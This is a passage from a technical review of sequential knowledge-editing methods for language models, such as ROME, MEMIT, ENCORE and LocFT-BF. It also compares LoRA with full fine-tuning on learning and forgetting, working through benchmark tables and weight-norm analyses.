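The first studies of long series of edits found severe damage. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one CounterFact fact at a time, with up to 1,000 edits for ROME and 2,000 for MEMIT. They also fine-tuned the layer that ROME edits, with and without Meng and colleagues' limits on how far each update could move each weight. Without the limits, the models degraded at once. With them, almost every new edit worked, but GPT-J retained only a handful of earlier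 edits at any time, so the limits did little to protect earlier edits from later ones.

ROME's edits lasted much longer, though locality fell steadily from the start. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts, the model suddenly lost nearly all its earlier edits and the ability to do four simple language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. With MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed in this way after about 1,400 edits. For both methods, the distance between the edited layers and their initial weights grew slowly during the gradual decline and jumped when the model collapsed.

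With ROME, a single edit could make the model collapse. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli took the edits that had triggered a collapse and applied each one first to a fresh model, the model still collapsed. On average, these edits moved the layer about 400 times as far as ordinary ones. A limit on how far each edit can move the layer should therefore block them, but it would not stop the slow drift that came before. With MEMIT, the edit that finally made the model collapse did not do so when applied first, so the collapse depended on the earlier edits.

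Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched for single edits that are destructive. They used ROME to make one CounterFact edit to each fresh copy of GPT-J, then screened the copies by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, and it is higher when a model predicts the text less well. The 30 copies with the highest perplexity did markedly worse on three benchmarks. After an edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J wrote incoherent text and scored close to random guessing. They found no collapses when they repeated the screening with zsRE.

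Locality tests can also miss damage to a model. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edit passed its locality test, but perplexity rose above 6,000 and accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell to 54.6%, barely better than chance. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, failed its locality test but left perplexity at 68 and PIQA accuracy at 70.8%.

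Yang, Sun and colleagues then made a series of edits to the same model, using the facts that had caused collapses. Nearly every combination of method and model broke down within dozens of edits. Separately, they produced models with chosen levels of perplexity. Llama-2-7B reached a perplexity of about 97 after 18 rounds of distance-limited fine-tuning, and 9,613 after a single ROME edit. The researchers chose these edits to reach a target, so the results are possible outcomes rather than typical ones.

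In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA models on eight tasks, from arithmetic to summarisation, after editing them with facts from the zsRE dataset. A single edit with KN, which alters the MLP weights of neurons it associates with a fact, reduced LLaMA-1-7B's performance to nearly zero on all eight tasks. With ROME, performance fluctuated but trended downwards over the first 20 edits to GPT-2 XL and the first 10 to LLaMA-1. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive weight change and propose RECT, which keeps only the entries of each update that are largest relative to the weights they change and sets the rest to zero. RECT limits how many weights each edit changes, but not how far those weights can move over a series of edits.

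### How edited layers come to dominate

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) tracked the weights through 10,000 CounterFact edits, made in 100 batches of 100. In Llama-3-8B, the Frobenius norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their initial values under MEMIT and to about twice under AlphaEdit. The norms rose with every update, while the matrices in other layers did not change. The matrices edited with MEMIT therefore ended up more than nine times their initial norm away from their initial weights.

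Some growth is almost inevitable when edits accumulate. For a matrix W and a change ΔW,

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

where ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The norm falls only if the change points against the existing weights strongly enough to outweigh the last term. Edits about record holders and company headquarters have no particular reason to do that.

The growth matters because a Transformer predicts the next token from a vector that sums the contributions of all its layers. In Llama-3-8B, this sum has 65 terms: the input vector, plus one contribution from attention and one from the MLP in each of 32 layers. If an edited matrix grows tenfold, its layer tends to contribute much longer vectors, which dominate the sum.

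Suppose the edited layer and the rest of the model contribute perpendicular vectors of length one. After the model normalises their sum to length one, each component is 0.71. If the edited layer's vector becomes ten times as long, its component rises to 0.995 and the other falls to 0.10, a seventh of its earlier value, even though the rest of the model still computes the same vector. Normalisation can't undo this because it rescales the whole sum and leaves the proportions unchanged.

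Before editing, the edited layers of Llama-3-8B accounted for less than 4% of the summed lengths of all the contributions on Wikipedia text. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, they accounted for 85%. Layer 8's share rose from about 1% to almost 40% with MEMIT, and to 7% with AlphaEdit. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". They argue that the edited layers override the others, which both helps the edits succeed and damages capability. These measurements fit that explanation but don't establish it, since a model with badly disturbed weights might fail even if their norm hadn't grown. A better test is to restrain the growth and see whether the damage stops.

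### ENCORE's two restraints

ENCORE makes two changes to MEMIT, one of which is to stop the search for the target vector earlier. MEMIT normally continues this search for a fixed number of steps or until the loss is very low. ENCORE ends it at or shortly after the point where the new answer becomes the most probable next token in every context used for training. Unedited Llama-3-8B recalls facts with an average probability of 0.49. After MEMIT edits, the new answers average 0.77, and early stopping lowers this to 0.41. A target closer to the layer's current output needs a smaller weight change, so early stopping also indirectly limits how far the weights move. But it isn't enough by itself. According to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Preteepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, the norm still tripled.

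The other change adds λₙ‖Ŵ − W0‖² to MEMIT's objective, where Ŵ is the edited matrix. MEMIT's formula then becomes

ΔW = RKᵀ (λC + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The papers call this a norm constraint, but it is a penalty and not a limit.

It is also unclear from which point the penalty measures distance. Gupta and colleagues call W0 the original matrix. But the formula includes only the facts in the current batch, so if every batch started from the initial weights, it would discard all the earlier batches. To keep them, W0 has to be the matrix as it stood before the current batch, and the penalty then restarts every time. A penalty on the total distance would need another term. If Wₜ is the current matrix, the formula would become

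ΔW = [RKᵀ − λₙ(Wₜ − W0)] (λC + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

where W0 now really is the initial matrix. The extra term pulls the weights back towards their initial values at each batch, and the published formula doesn't have it. ENCORE therefore appears to keep total growth down by making each batch's step smaller.

The scores below were measured after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. As in earlier CounterFact tests, reliability and generalisation are the percentage of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one, so chance would give about 50%.

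| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| With norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

MEMIT's three scores near 50% suggest that the model can no longer tell the answers apart. The penalty accounts for most of the recovery in the editing scores. On six general tasks, ENCORE stayed close to the unedited model throughout, although Llama-3-8B needed both changes to do so. Each task had only 100 test questions, so an average over the six has a margin of error of a couple of points. ENCORE takes 3.35 seconds per edit, compared with 8.71 for MEMIT, because its search stops sooner.

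Edits can change other facts even when they preserve the model's capabilities. In GPT-2 XL, locality was 60.0% after 10,000 ENCORE edits, whereas Meng and colleagues measured 78.1% on CounterFact before any editing. ENCORE's benefit also varies by model and dataset. Plain MEMIT achieved almost the same editing scores on GPT-2 XL, and on zsRE ENCORE lowered Llama-3-8B's reliability from 96.5% to 93.2%.

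The same penalty did not help EMMET, a version of ROME that writes a batch of facts at once and, like ROME, requires the layer to return every new value exactly. In Llama-2-7B, compared with no penalty, the penalty weight that gave the best editing scores raised reliability from 93.9% to 94.2%, but lowered locality from 58.1% to 54.4% and also reduced capability. A weight five times larger left capability roughly unchanged but reduced reliability to 90.4%. Gupta and colleagues leave the theoretical reason open.

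The equality requirement probably explains much of it. Under a penalty, MEMIT's edits can fall slightly short of each new fact, but EMMET's must still take full effect, so only their direction can change. As the penalty grows, EMMET's edit moves away from the change that disturbs ordinary text least and towards the change with the smallest norm. In the earlier two-weight example for ROME, the smallest change caused about 25 times as much disturbance as ROME's. Reducing the norm of an edit that must still take full effect can therefore do more harm than leaving it larger.

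AlphaEdit's objective already includes a norm penalty, but the norm of its edited matrices still doubled. When Gupta and colleagues removed the penalty, all editing scores for both Llama models fell to zero, and the norm became too large to compute after about 300 edits. This is weaker evidence for restraining the norm than it seems, because AlphaEdit also needs the penalty to compute its update. Without the penalty, the matrix it has to invert is singular when there are few new keys in a layer of thousands of dimensions.

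### Going through all the edits together

These studies gave fine-tuning a poor reputation for long series of edits. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the cause is the usual editing procedure, which trains on one fact until the model has learned it and never returns to it. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of examples several times, in passes called epochs. In the usual editing procedure, nothing in the objective for the thousandth fact protects the first 999, for the same reason that training on Sawe does not protect Assefa.

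They compared the two procedures on 1,000 facts, and both updated on one fact at each step. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B on zsRE. Capability is the average score on five benchmarks, which was 57.26 before editing. FT-L and FT-M train the MLP in one layer, and FT-L is the only method in the table with a distance limit. AdaLoRA and RoseLoRA are variants of LoRA. AdaLoRA adapts the rank of each matrix's change, and RoseLoRA restricts the change to a few rows and columns.

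| Method | Reliability, one fact at a time | Reliability, epochs | Capability, one fact at a time | Capability, epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.00% | 0.00% | 14.96 | 23.47 |
| FT-M | 75.30% | 99.70% | 28.30 | 39.30 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.80% | 90.50% | 44.81 | 49.89 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.30% | 1.00% | 57.13 | 57.38 |

The edited model had to write each answer itself, which avoids the inflated scores common in the editing literature. To explain the 25% that FT-M missed, Yang, Tang and colleagues divided the 1,000 facts into five groups in the order of training. By the end of one-at-a-time training, the model got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first, because later training had overwritten the early facts. After five epochs over all the facts, it got at least 97% of every group right.

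Using epochs didn't reliably protect the models' capability. When FT-M edited Mistral-7B on zsRE, reliability rose from 41.1% to 100%, but the model's capability score fell from 18.14 to 15.64. It had been 44.82 before editing. When AdaLoRA edited LLaMA-3 on CounterFact, the capability score fell from 49.88 to 39.27. Revisiting earlier edits protects them, but no epoch includes examples of the model's other abilities.

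FT-L stayed near zero because of its objective, which Yang, Tang and colleagues describe as training only on the last token of the answer. If "Sawe" were the last token of the new answer, FT-L would train the model to produce "Sawe" but not to begin with "Sabastian". This differs from the flaw described earlier, but in both cases the model doesn't learn to write the tokens in order, and no training schedule can fix that.

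FT-L's loss of capability is more worrying than its reliability, because its capability score fell to 14.96 despite the distance limit. The paper reports no weight distances, so the limit may have been too loose or may have reset with every edit. RoseLoRA preserved capability almost perfectly, but only because it learned almost nothing, which shows why side effects alone are not enough to judge a method.

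### Batch size and location

Updating on many facts at once protected capability. When Yang, Tang and colleagues increased the batch size, the capability of FT-M, a localised fine-tuning method, rose on zsRE above that of AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant, which gained little. A comparison of capability would therefore have favoured AdaLoRA at batch size 1 and FT-M at a larger batch size. Larger batches also reduced generalisation, slightly for FT-M and more noticeably for AdaLoRA.

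The paper attributes the gain to less noisy gradients, since averaging over many facts cancels what is specific to each. Larger batches may also have helped by limiting how far the weights move in total. An epoch over 1,000 facts takes 1,000 steps at batch size 1 but only 10 at batch size 100, so at the same learning rate an Adam-like optimiser can move the weights only about a hundredth as far per epoch. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the reduction in noise.

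Yang, Tang and colleagues also looked for the best place to train. In every layer of three models, they separately trained the whole layer, the attention part, the MLP, and each of the MLP's two matrices. For LLaMA-3-8B, this meant 160 runs on 1,000 zsRE facts. Reliability was nearly perfect in almost all of these locations. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that many layers can be edited successfully, regardless of where tracing locates the fact.

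Generalisation and capability did depend on which part of the model was trained. Generalisation was highest when training early layers, roughly the third to the eighth, and improved when a larger part of the layer was trained. Capability held up best when training later layers and when only one MLP matrix could change. The paper gives priority to capability, on the grounds that more varied training prompts can repair poor generalisation. It selects the MLP output matrix of layer 22 in LLaMA-3 and of layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B, but all of layer 23 in Mistral. Its method, LocFT-BF, trains only these parts, in epochs and with larger batches, and sets no limit on how far the weights move.

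The next comparison uses 3,000 zsRE edits. Each cell gives reliability, then capability.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – / 57.26 | – / 44.82 | – / 58.52 |
| MEMIT | 26.23% / 25.67 | 24.30% / 18.11 | 39.57% / 47.87 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50% / 54.71 | 3.30% / 15.13 | 2.70% / 16.31 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97% / 57.04 | 98.93% / 42.73 | 98.87% / 59.07 |

LocFT-BF is also much faster than AlphaEdit here, taking 0.27 seconds per edit in LLaMA-3 against 12.31. Its weakness was generalisation on CounterFact, where the test prompts put irrelevant text before the question. MEMIT, which trains with such prefixes, scored 48.5% in LLaMA-3, against 33.2% for LocFT-BF. When Yang, Tang and colleagues added similar prefixes to LocFT-BF's training, its score rose to 50.9% with no meaningful loss of capability. This supports the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning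 on a single prompt generalises poorly because of the training data.

The methods were not tuned equally. LocFT-BF's edit location was chosen for each model by a search that used some of the benchmarks that later measured capability, whereas the other methods kept their published settings apart from batch size. AlphaEdit's near-total failure in two of the three models may partly reflect settings that don't suit those models. But unequal tuning seems unlikely to account for a 34-point lead in LLaMA-3. LocFT-BF's choice of location also transferred reasonably well to a model of a different design. Editing a default late layer in that model with facts from the QAEdit benchmark gave 96.3% reliability and reduced capability from 47.10 to 45.56.

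### Why the sweep left out full fine-tuning

Yang, Tang and colleagues excluded full fine-tuning and the training of several layers from their sweep because these performed poorly and damaged capability. But in an appendix they compare full fine-tuning with LocFT-BF, using the same training library for both and the facts from the 3,000-edit comparison. Neither method limits how far the weights move from their initial values. Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and capability on zsRE.

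| Weights that could change | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.47% / 87.57% / 40.44 | 96.43% / 87.40% / 16.07 | 99.17% / 84.73% / 59.05 |
| One matrix or layer | 95.07% / 79.10% / 56.03 | 95.00% / 71.43% / 41.38 | 98.77% / 75.67% / 60.83 |

The results for LLaMA-3 and especially Mistral fit the paper's conclusion that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical editing, but those for Qwen do not. On one dataset, full fine-tuning of Qwen generalised nine points better and left capability slightly higher than before editing. Qwen's capability fell five points after editing on CounterFact and less than half a point after editing on a third dataset.

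Full fine-tuning edited at least as reliably as localised training in all three models and generalised better. The table doesn't include results for full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate or with a limit on the distance from the initial weights. Some of the extra generalisation might remain under either condition. The sweep excluded full fine-tuning, which makes this obvious experiment easy to overlook.

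### A hundred thousand edits

On zsRE, LocFT-BF's reliability stayed near 100% in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the number of edits rose from 3,000 to 100,000. Capability stayed close to that of the unedited models, but generalisation declined. Models edited with RLEdit, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes, or UltraEdit, which calculates them directly, lost capability sharply beyond 20,000 edits. In Qwen2.5-72B, LocFT-BF wrote 100,000 facts with 99.8% reliability and 57.6% generalisation, and capability fell from 64.84 to 62.54.

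One matrix can evidently take in many facts without ruining the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training a single part of a model must exhaust its capacity after a few hundred changes, as Zhu and colleagues suggested for BERT-Base, although a matrix in a modern model is far larger than one of BERT's blocks. The gap between 99.8% and 57.6% is a reason for caution, because it means that for about two facts in five, the model gives the new answer to the question it trained on but not to a rephrasing. Yang, Tang and colleagues measured capability rather than locality, so we can't tell from their runs how many neighbouring facts changed.

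### Is it still the same task?

One could defend the older results by arguing that LocFT-BF solves an easier problem. Edits in a series are supposed to arrive one at a time, but LocFT-BF has all 3,000 facts before it starts, and the other methods don't.

Yang, Tang and colleagues answer that facts rarely arrive one by one, and that a developer can store them when they do. The developer can add each new fact to the accumulated set and fine-tune again, or collect a small batch first. They argue that both approaches are feasible because training takes so little compute, but they don't report testing either.

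Training time depends heavily on whether the developer trains once on all the facts or retrains on the whole accumulated set as new ones arrive. At 0.27 seconds per fact, a single run on 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes. Retraining after every new fact means processing about 4.5 million facts in total, which takes about two weeks. Retraining after every 100 new facts reduces this to about three and a half hours. At 100,000 facts, retraining after every one would take over forty years, and retraining after every thousand would take about sixteen days. Retraining on the accumulated set therefore works well for batches, but not for a large model service that has to apply each correction immediately.

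Locate-and-edit methods would also benefit from editing more facts in each batch. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* reports that larger batches greatly improved AlphaEdit's reliability on CounterFact in Llama-3-8B, as the table shows.

| Facts per batch | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MEMIT with both ENCORE restraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.3% | 57.8% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 72.7% | 88.8% |
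| 1,000 | 74.5% | 91.3% | 84.3% |

With 10 facts per batch, the version of MEMIT with both restraints did far better than AlphaEdit, but with 1,000 per batch, AlphaEdit did better. The restraints matter most when many separate updates accumulate. So the reply is right that part of LocFT-BF's lead may come from access to all the facts. A fairer comparison would give AlphaEdit all the facts in one batch, or give fine-tuning the same batches in the same order.

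Even with this reply, the older conclusion about fine-tuning doesn't hold. FT-M's reliability in LLaMA-3 rose by 24 points with the same layer, loss and facts, because training returned to earlier facts. The low scores came from training without the list of previous edits. Sometimes that is unavoidable, for instance when different people edit a model without sharing their data. But a developer who has the list and the initial weights can restart from those weights for each new batch and train on all the edits so far. The weight distance is then that of one fine-tuning run, however many batches came before, so a limit on that run also limits the total.

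## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared on learning and forgetting

The editing experiments left out full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, but researchers have compared it with LoRA on larger tasks, such as teaching a model to program or solve mathematics problems. The training sets for these tasks hold millions of tokens or more, so the amounts of forgetting don't carry over to correcting one marathon record. The question is still which method forgets less when both learn equally well.

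### The claim that LoRA forgets less

LoRA is usually said to forget less than full fine-tuning, and the usual source is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They used both methods to train Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Instruction fine-tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million of mathematical ones, for up to 16 epochs. LoRA was applied to every matrix in the Transformer blocks, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Neither method had a limit on how far the weights could move from their initial values.

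Learning was measured on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Forgetting was measured by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where a higher average means the model forgot less.

After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the Python problems and the best LoRA run, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. Retention was 54.5% for full fine-tuning and 61.7% for LoRA. LoRA learned less and forgot less, so these two runs don't show which method retains more for the same amount of learning. The next table pairs runs from the paper that learned about equally well. Each cell gives learning, then retention.

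| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% / 61.7% (20 billion tokens) | 21.8% / 59.9% (4 billion tokens) |
| Code, instructions | 49.8% / 63.1% (4 epochs) | 49.7% / 44.6% (8 epochs) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% / 62.0% (16 billion tokens) | 22.4% / 62.9% (4 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 62.5% / 59.9% (4 epochs) | 64.1% / 59.9% (2 epochs) |

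LoRA had a large advantage on programming instructions and a small one on raw code. On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned slightly more than LoRA and retained at least as much. Biderman and colleagues interpret their curves similarly, finding LoRA preferable for code and full fine-tuning preferable for mathematics.

Which method forgets less can also depend on the length of training. On a general mixture of instructions and conversations, full fine-tuning retained more than LoRA at any rank after two epochs (66.0%), but less than LoRA at any rank after six (62.1%). On programming instructions, stopping early would not have closed the gap, because full fine-tuning had already fallen to 59.5% after one epoch, below LoRA's 63.1% after four.

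Biderman and colleagues also tried adding weight decay or dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, to full fine-tuning on the programming instructions. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Forgetting stayed about as high with either one. Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero, whereas L2-SP pulls it towards its initial value, so only L2-SP penalises distance from the initial weights.

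### One learning rate per method

For each method, Biderman and colleagues swept the learning rate and used the one that gave the best score on the new task. This is a sensible way to measure how much each method can learn, but a poor way to compare forgetting, because it always favors the last few points of success, which can come with a lot of extra forgetting. That happened when Zhu and colleagues removed their limit on distance from the initial weights.

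In the sweep, full fine-tuning was also less sensitive to the learning rate than LoRA. Besides its best rate, it reached at least 90% of its best score at two other rates for code and three for mathematics, while LoRA did so at none. This suggests that full fine-tuning can use a rate other than its best and still learn nearly as much.

Liu and colleagues pretrained two copies of a 123-million-weight GPT-2 on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and the other with Muon. They then trained both models on mathematics, using full fine-tuning at four learning rates and LoRA at five learning rates for each of four ranks. Every 300 steps of each 6,100-step run, they measured learning by the loss on held-out mathematics problems and forgetting by the loss on held-out web text. This gave about 80 checkpoints of full fine-tuning with the matching optimiser and about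 400 of LoRA for each pretrained model.

When full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This was true even though the comparison included five times as many LoRA checkpoints as full fine-tuning checkpoints. The result was the same for Llama-2-7B on the same mathematics data, measured by benchmark accuracy instead of loss, with four learning rates per method and LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256.

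Liu and colleagues reproduced the 2024 finding when they kept only the learning rate at which each method learned best. When they picked smaller rates from the same Llama runs, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Under the best-rate rule, LoRA also forgot more at rank 64 than at rank 256, mainly because the learning rates differed. Training at rank 256 diverged at the highest rate, so they had to select a lower one.

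This evidence is less conclusive than it seems, because the LoRA learning rates that Liu and colleagues list are all for mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning to be as good or better. Nobody has run the same test on LoRA's most impressive result, the gap of more than 18 points on programming instructions. Full fine-tuning had forgotten so much by the end of the first epoch that a lower learning rate could plausibly close much of that gap, but this is a guess.

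The confound is common. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* reviews 64 papers that compare adapter methods. Only seven clearly used validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three values, and only nine clearly trained both methods several times and reported the variation.

### Why the optimiser should match

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when they were fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining, whether AdamW or Muon. This held for mathematics, programming and general instructions. Models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot far more for the same amount of learning. At each step, plain gradient descent makes the smallest weight change, measured by the Frobenius norm, that achieves a given improvement,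 so a small change by this measure evidently isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

The explanation they offer starts from an estimate of forgetting for one layer, ½ E‖ΔW x‖², where x is an input that the layer receives on pretraining text and E is the average over such inputs. Apart from the factor of a half, this is the disturbance that ROME minimises. Its size depends on the shape of x as well as on ΔW. If ε is the largest change to any single weight, no output can move by more than

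ε × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

If no single weight changes by more than ε, an input of length one with 16,384 entries can move an output by at most ε when all its length is in one entry, but by up to 128ε when the entries are equal, because their absolute values then sum to 128. An optimiser that keeps single-weight changes small therefore limits changes to a model's outputs best when the model's inputs are concentrated in a few entries. Liu and colleagues found that AdamW produces such models, with much sparser inputs than models trained with Muon, which limits the spectral norm of the weight change instead.

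They prove from this that matching the optimisers gives close to the least forgetting possible for a given gain on the new task. The proof assumes that forgetting exactly equals the estimate above and that the optimiser is strongly linked to the shape of the inputs, and it ignores constant factors. The experiments are better evidence, although most used a very small model.

A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers can't easily explain Biderman and colleagues' 2024 results. They used LionW to fine-tune Llama-2, which had been pretrained with AdamW. But Lion updates weights using the sign of a smoothed gradient, and Liu and colleagues place it in the same family as Adam.

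### What low rank costs in distance

Biderman and colleagues mention a common hypothesis that LoRA keeps a model close to its initial weights because it trains fewer parameters. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues report weight distances for LoRA and full fine-tuning side by side, so the hypothesis can only be judged by reasoning, which doesn't support it.

Consider the first training step under plain gradient descent. Full fine-tuning changes W by −η g xᵀ. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the resulting change in W, which for a single token is

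−η (α/r)² g (AᵀA x)ᵀ

LoRA thus uses AᵀAx where full fine-tuning uses x, much as ROME uses C⁻¹k where plain gradient descent uses k. But ROME computes C from ordinary text, while LoRA's A is still random at this point.

Because LoRA's first update passes through a random matrix, it has to be larger than that of full fine-tuning to have the same effect on the output for x. For a weight matrix with n inputs, it has to be about √(n/r) times as large in Frobenius norm, where r is the rank. With 4,096 inputs, that is 16 times as large at rank 16 and 4 times as large at rank 256. Side effects on other inputs grow in proportion to the size of the update. The table gives the typical effect on an unrelated input of the same length as x in a random direction, as a share of the effect on x.

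| Method | Step length for the same effect on x | Effect on an unrelated input |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1/64 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 4 | 1/16 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 | 1/4 |

This may partly explain why higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off in Liu and colleagues' experiments, though those experiments don't test the cause. The calculation covers only one step with one token. Later steps also train A, which can turn towards useful directions, and Adam rescales the updates of both factors. Real inputs also don't point in random directions. Still, the calculation shows that a change made with few trainable parameters can require moving the weights further than one made with many.

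Rank has the opposite effect when the learning rate is fixed at its best value for learning. Biderman and colleagues found that higher ranks learned more and forgot more, and they suggest using rank to choose the balance between learning and forgetting. The two findings are compatible, because a higher rank can increase both learning and forgetting while also reducing how much is forgotten for a given amount of learning.

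### Results that favour LoRA

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* reports the widest gap in LoRA's favour, with 0.6% forgetting for LoRA and 19.9% for full fine-tuning in its BERT-Base experiment. Full fine-tuning still had higher final accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%), even though these figures already include the forgetting.

Forgetting here is the average drop, in percentage points, on the three earlier tasks. Adding it back to the final accuracy gives the average accuracy just after the model had trained on each task, which was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the most common answer also scores about 60% on the usual validation sets for these four tasks, so LoRA had probably learned almost nothing and had little to forget.

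The likely cause is again the learning rate. Both methods used a rate of 0.00002, which is ordinary for full fine-tuning but very low for LoRA, and LoRA could change only two of the attention matrices in each block. In a longer sequence of six tasks, LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6%, but it lost 35.8 to 37.5 points on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. A model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lose about 37 points on that validation set.

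The study attributes the low forgetting to frozen weights rather than low rank. Training only the classifier on top of BERT gave 3.1% forgetting, close to LoRA's 2.6% in the same set of runs. Training the top block as well raised forgetting to 13.2%. This explanation is reasonable, but a frozen model also can't learn much, and the comparison doesn't control for how much each configuration learned.

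*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* compared six adapter methods more carefully and found that LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples each of mathematics and programming, and also tested an image generator. It chose a learning rate for each method separately, approximately matched the number of trainable parameters and repeated the language runs with three random seeds. It measured forgetting in the language models as the rise in loss on encyclopaedia text. The result is good evidence that plain LoRA tends to forget less than its more elaborate variants, such as PiSSA, which starts training from the largest singular components of the initial matrix and often forgot more. The six methods did not include full fine-tuning, so the result does not show how LoRA compares with it.

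Which method forgets less can also depend on the data. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached about 92.9% accuracy, but full fine-tuning forgot less (5.3 against 6.6 for LoRA). In another, LoRA was more accurate (90.1% against 87.6%) and forgot less (0.4 against 2.7).

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for a difference between the weights produced by LoRA and by full fine-tuning. A matrix's leading singular vectors are those with the largest singular values, and they contribute most to its output. The researchers compared the ten leading singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the initial matrix. They call a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if it is nearly perpendicular to every initial vector, as judged by a threshold on the cosine of the angle between them.

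In high dimensions, a vector is normally nearly perpendicular to every direction in a complete set. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector at the same angle to all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. If the initial matrix has a largest singular value of 10, and training adds a rank-one change of size 12 along such a vector, the new direction then has the largest singular value.

Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among the leading vectors. In the Llama-2-7B models released by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA produced them at ranks up to at least 256, but it produced none at rank 2048 on mathematics.

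A low-rank change has few nonzero singular values to make up its Frobenius distance, which helps explain the link with rank. At distance δ and rank r, its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any input, must be at least δ/√r. At a distance of 12, the spectral norm is at least 3 for a rank-16 change but can be below 0.2 for a rank-4096 change. A Frobenius limit prevents a large spectral norm only if it is tight, while a spectral limit like the one NB-LoRA offers bounds it directly.

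Shuttleworth and colleagues then linked intruders to forgetting. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Across the checkpoints, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97. For the Llama models it was 0.59. These correlations are weak evidence that intruders cause forgetting, because a higher learning rate produces more intruders and also moves the weights further.

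They therefore shrank the leading intruder in each matrix to a fraction of its size and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. The next table gives some of the results as relative changes.

| Model and training data | LoRA rank | Intruder shrunk to | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 70% | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 30% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
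| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 30% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | 30% | −1.6% | −37.5% |

The third row shows that intruder dimensions sometimes contain much of what the model has learned. In the other rows, the repair removed a third of the forgetting with little or no loss of learning. A developer could apply it after training without any pretraining data, but would need a way to measure forgetting to choose the fraction.

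As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank an initial singular vector of similar size instead, and forgetting rose. The control is not quite fair, because shrinking an intruder usually brings the matrix back towards its initial weights, while shrinking an initial vector takes it further away. Reducing the whole LoRA change until it covered the same distance would be a better test of whether the intruders' direction matters. The comparison of six adapter methods gives some evidence on this question. Restoring the parts of each matrix that belong to its largest initial singular values reduced forgetting more than restoring other parts, even in some cases where the edit was smaller.

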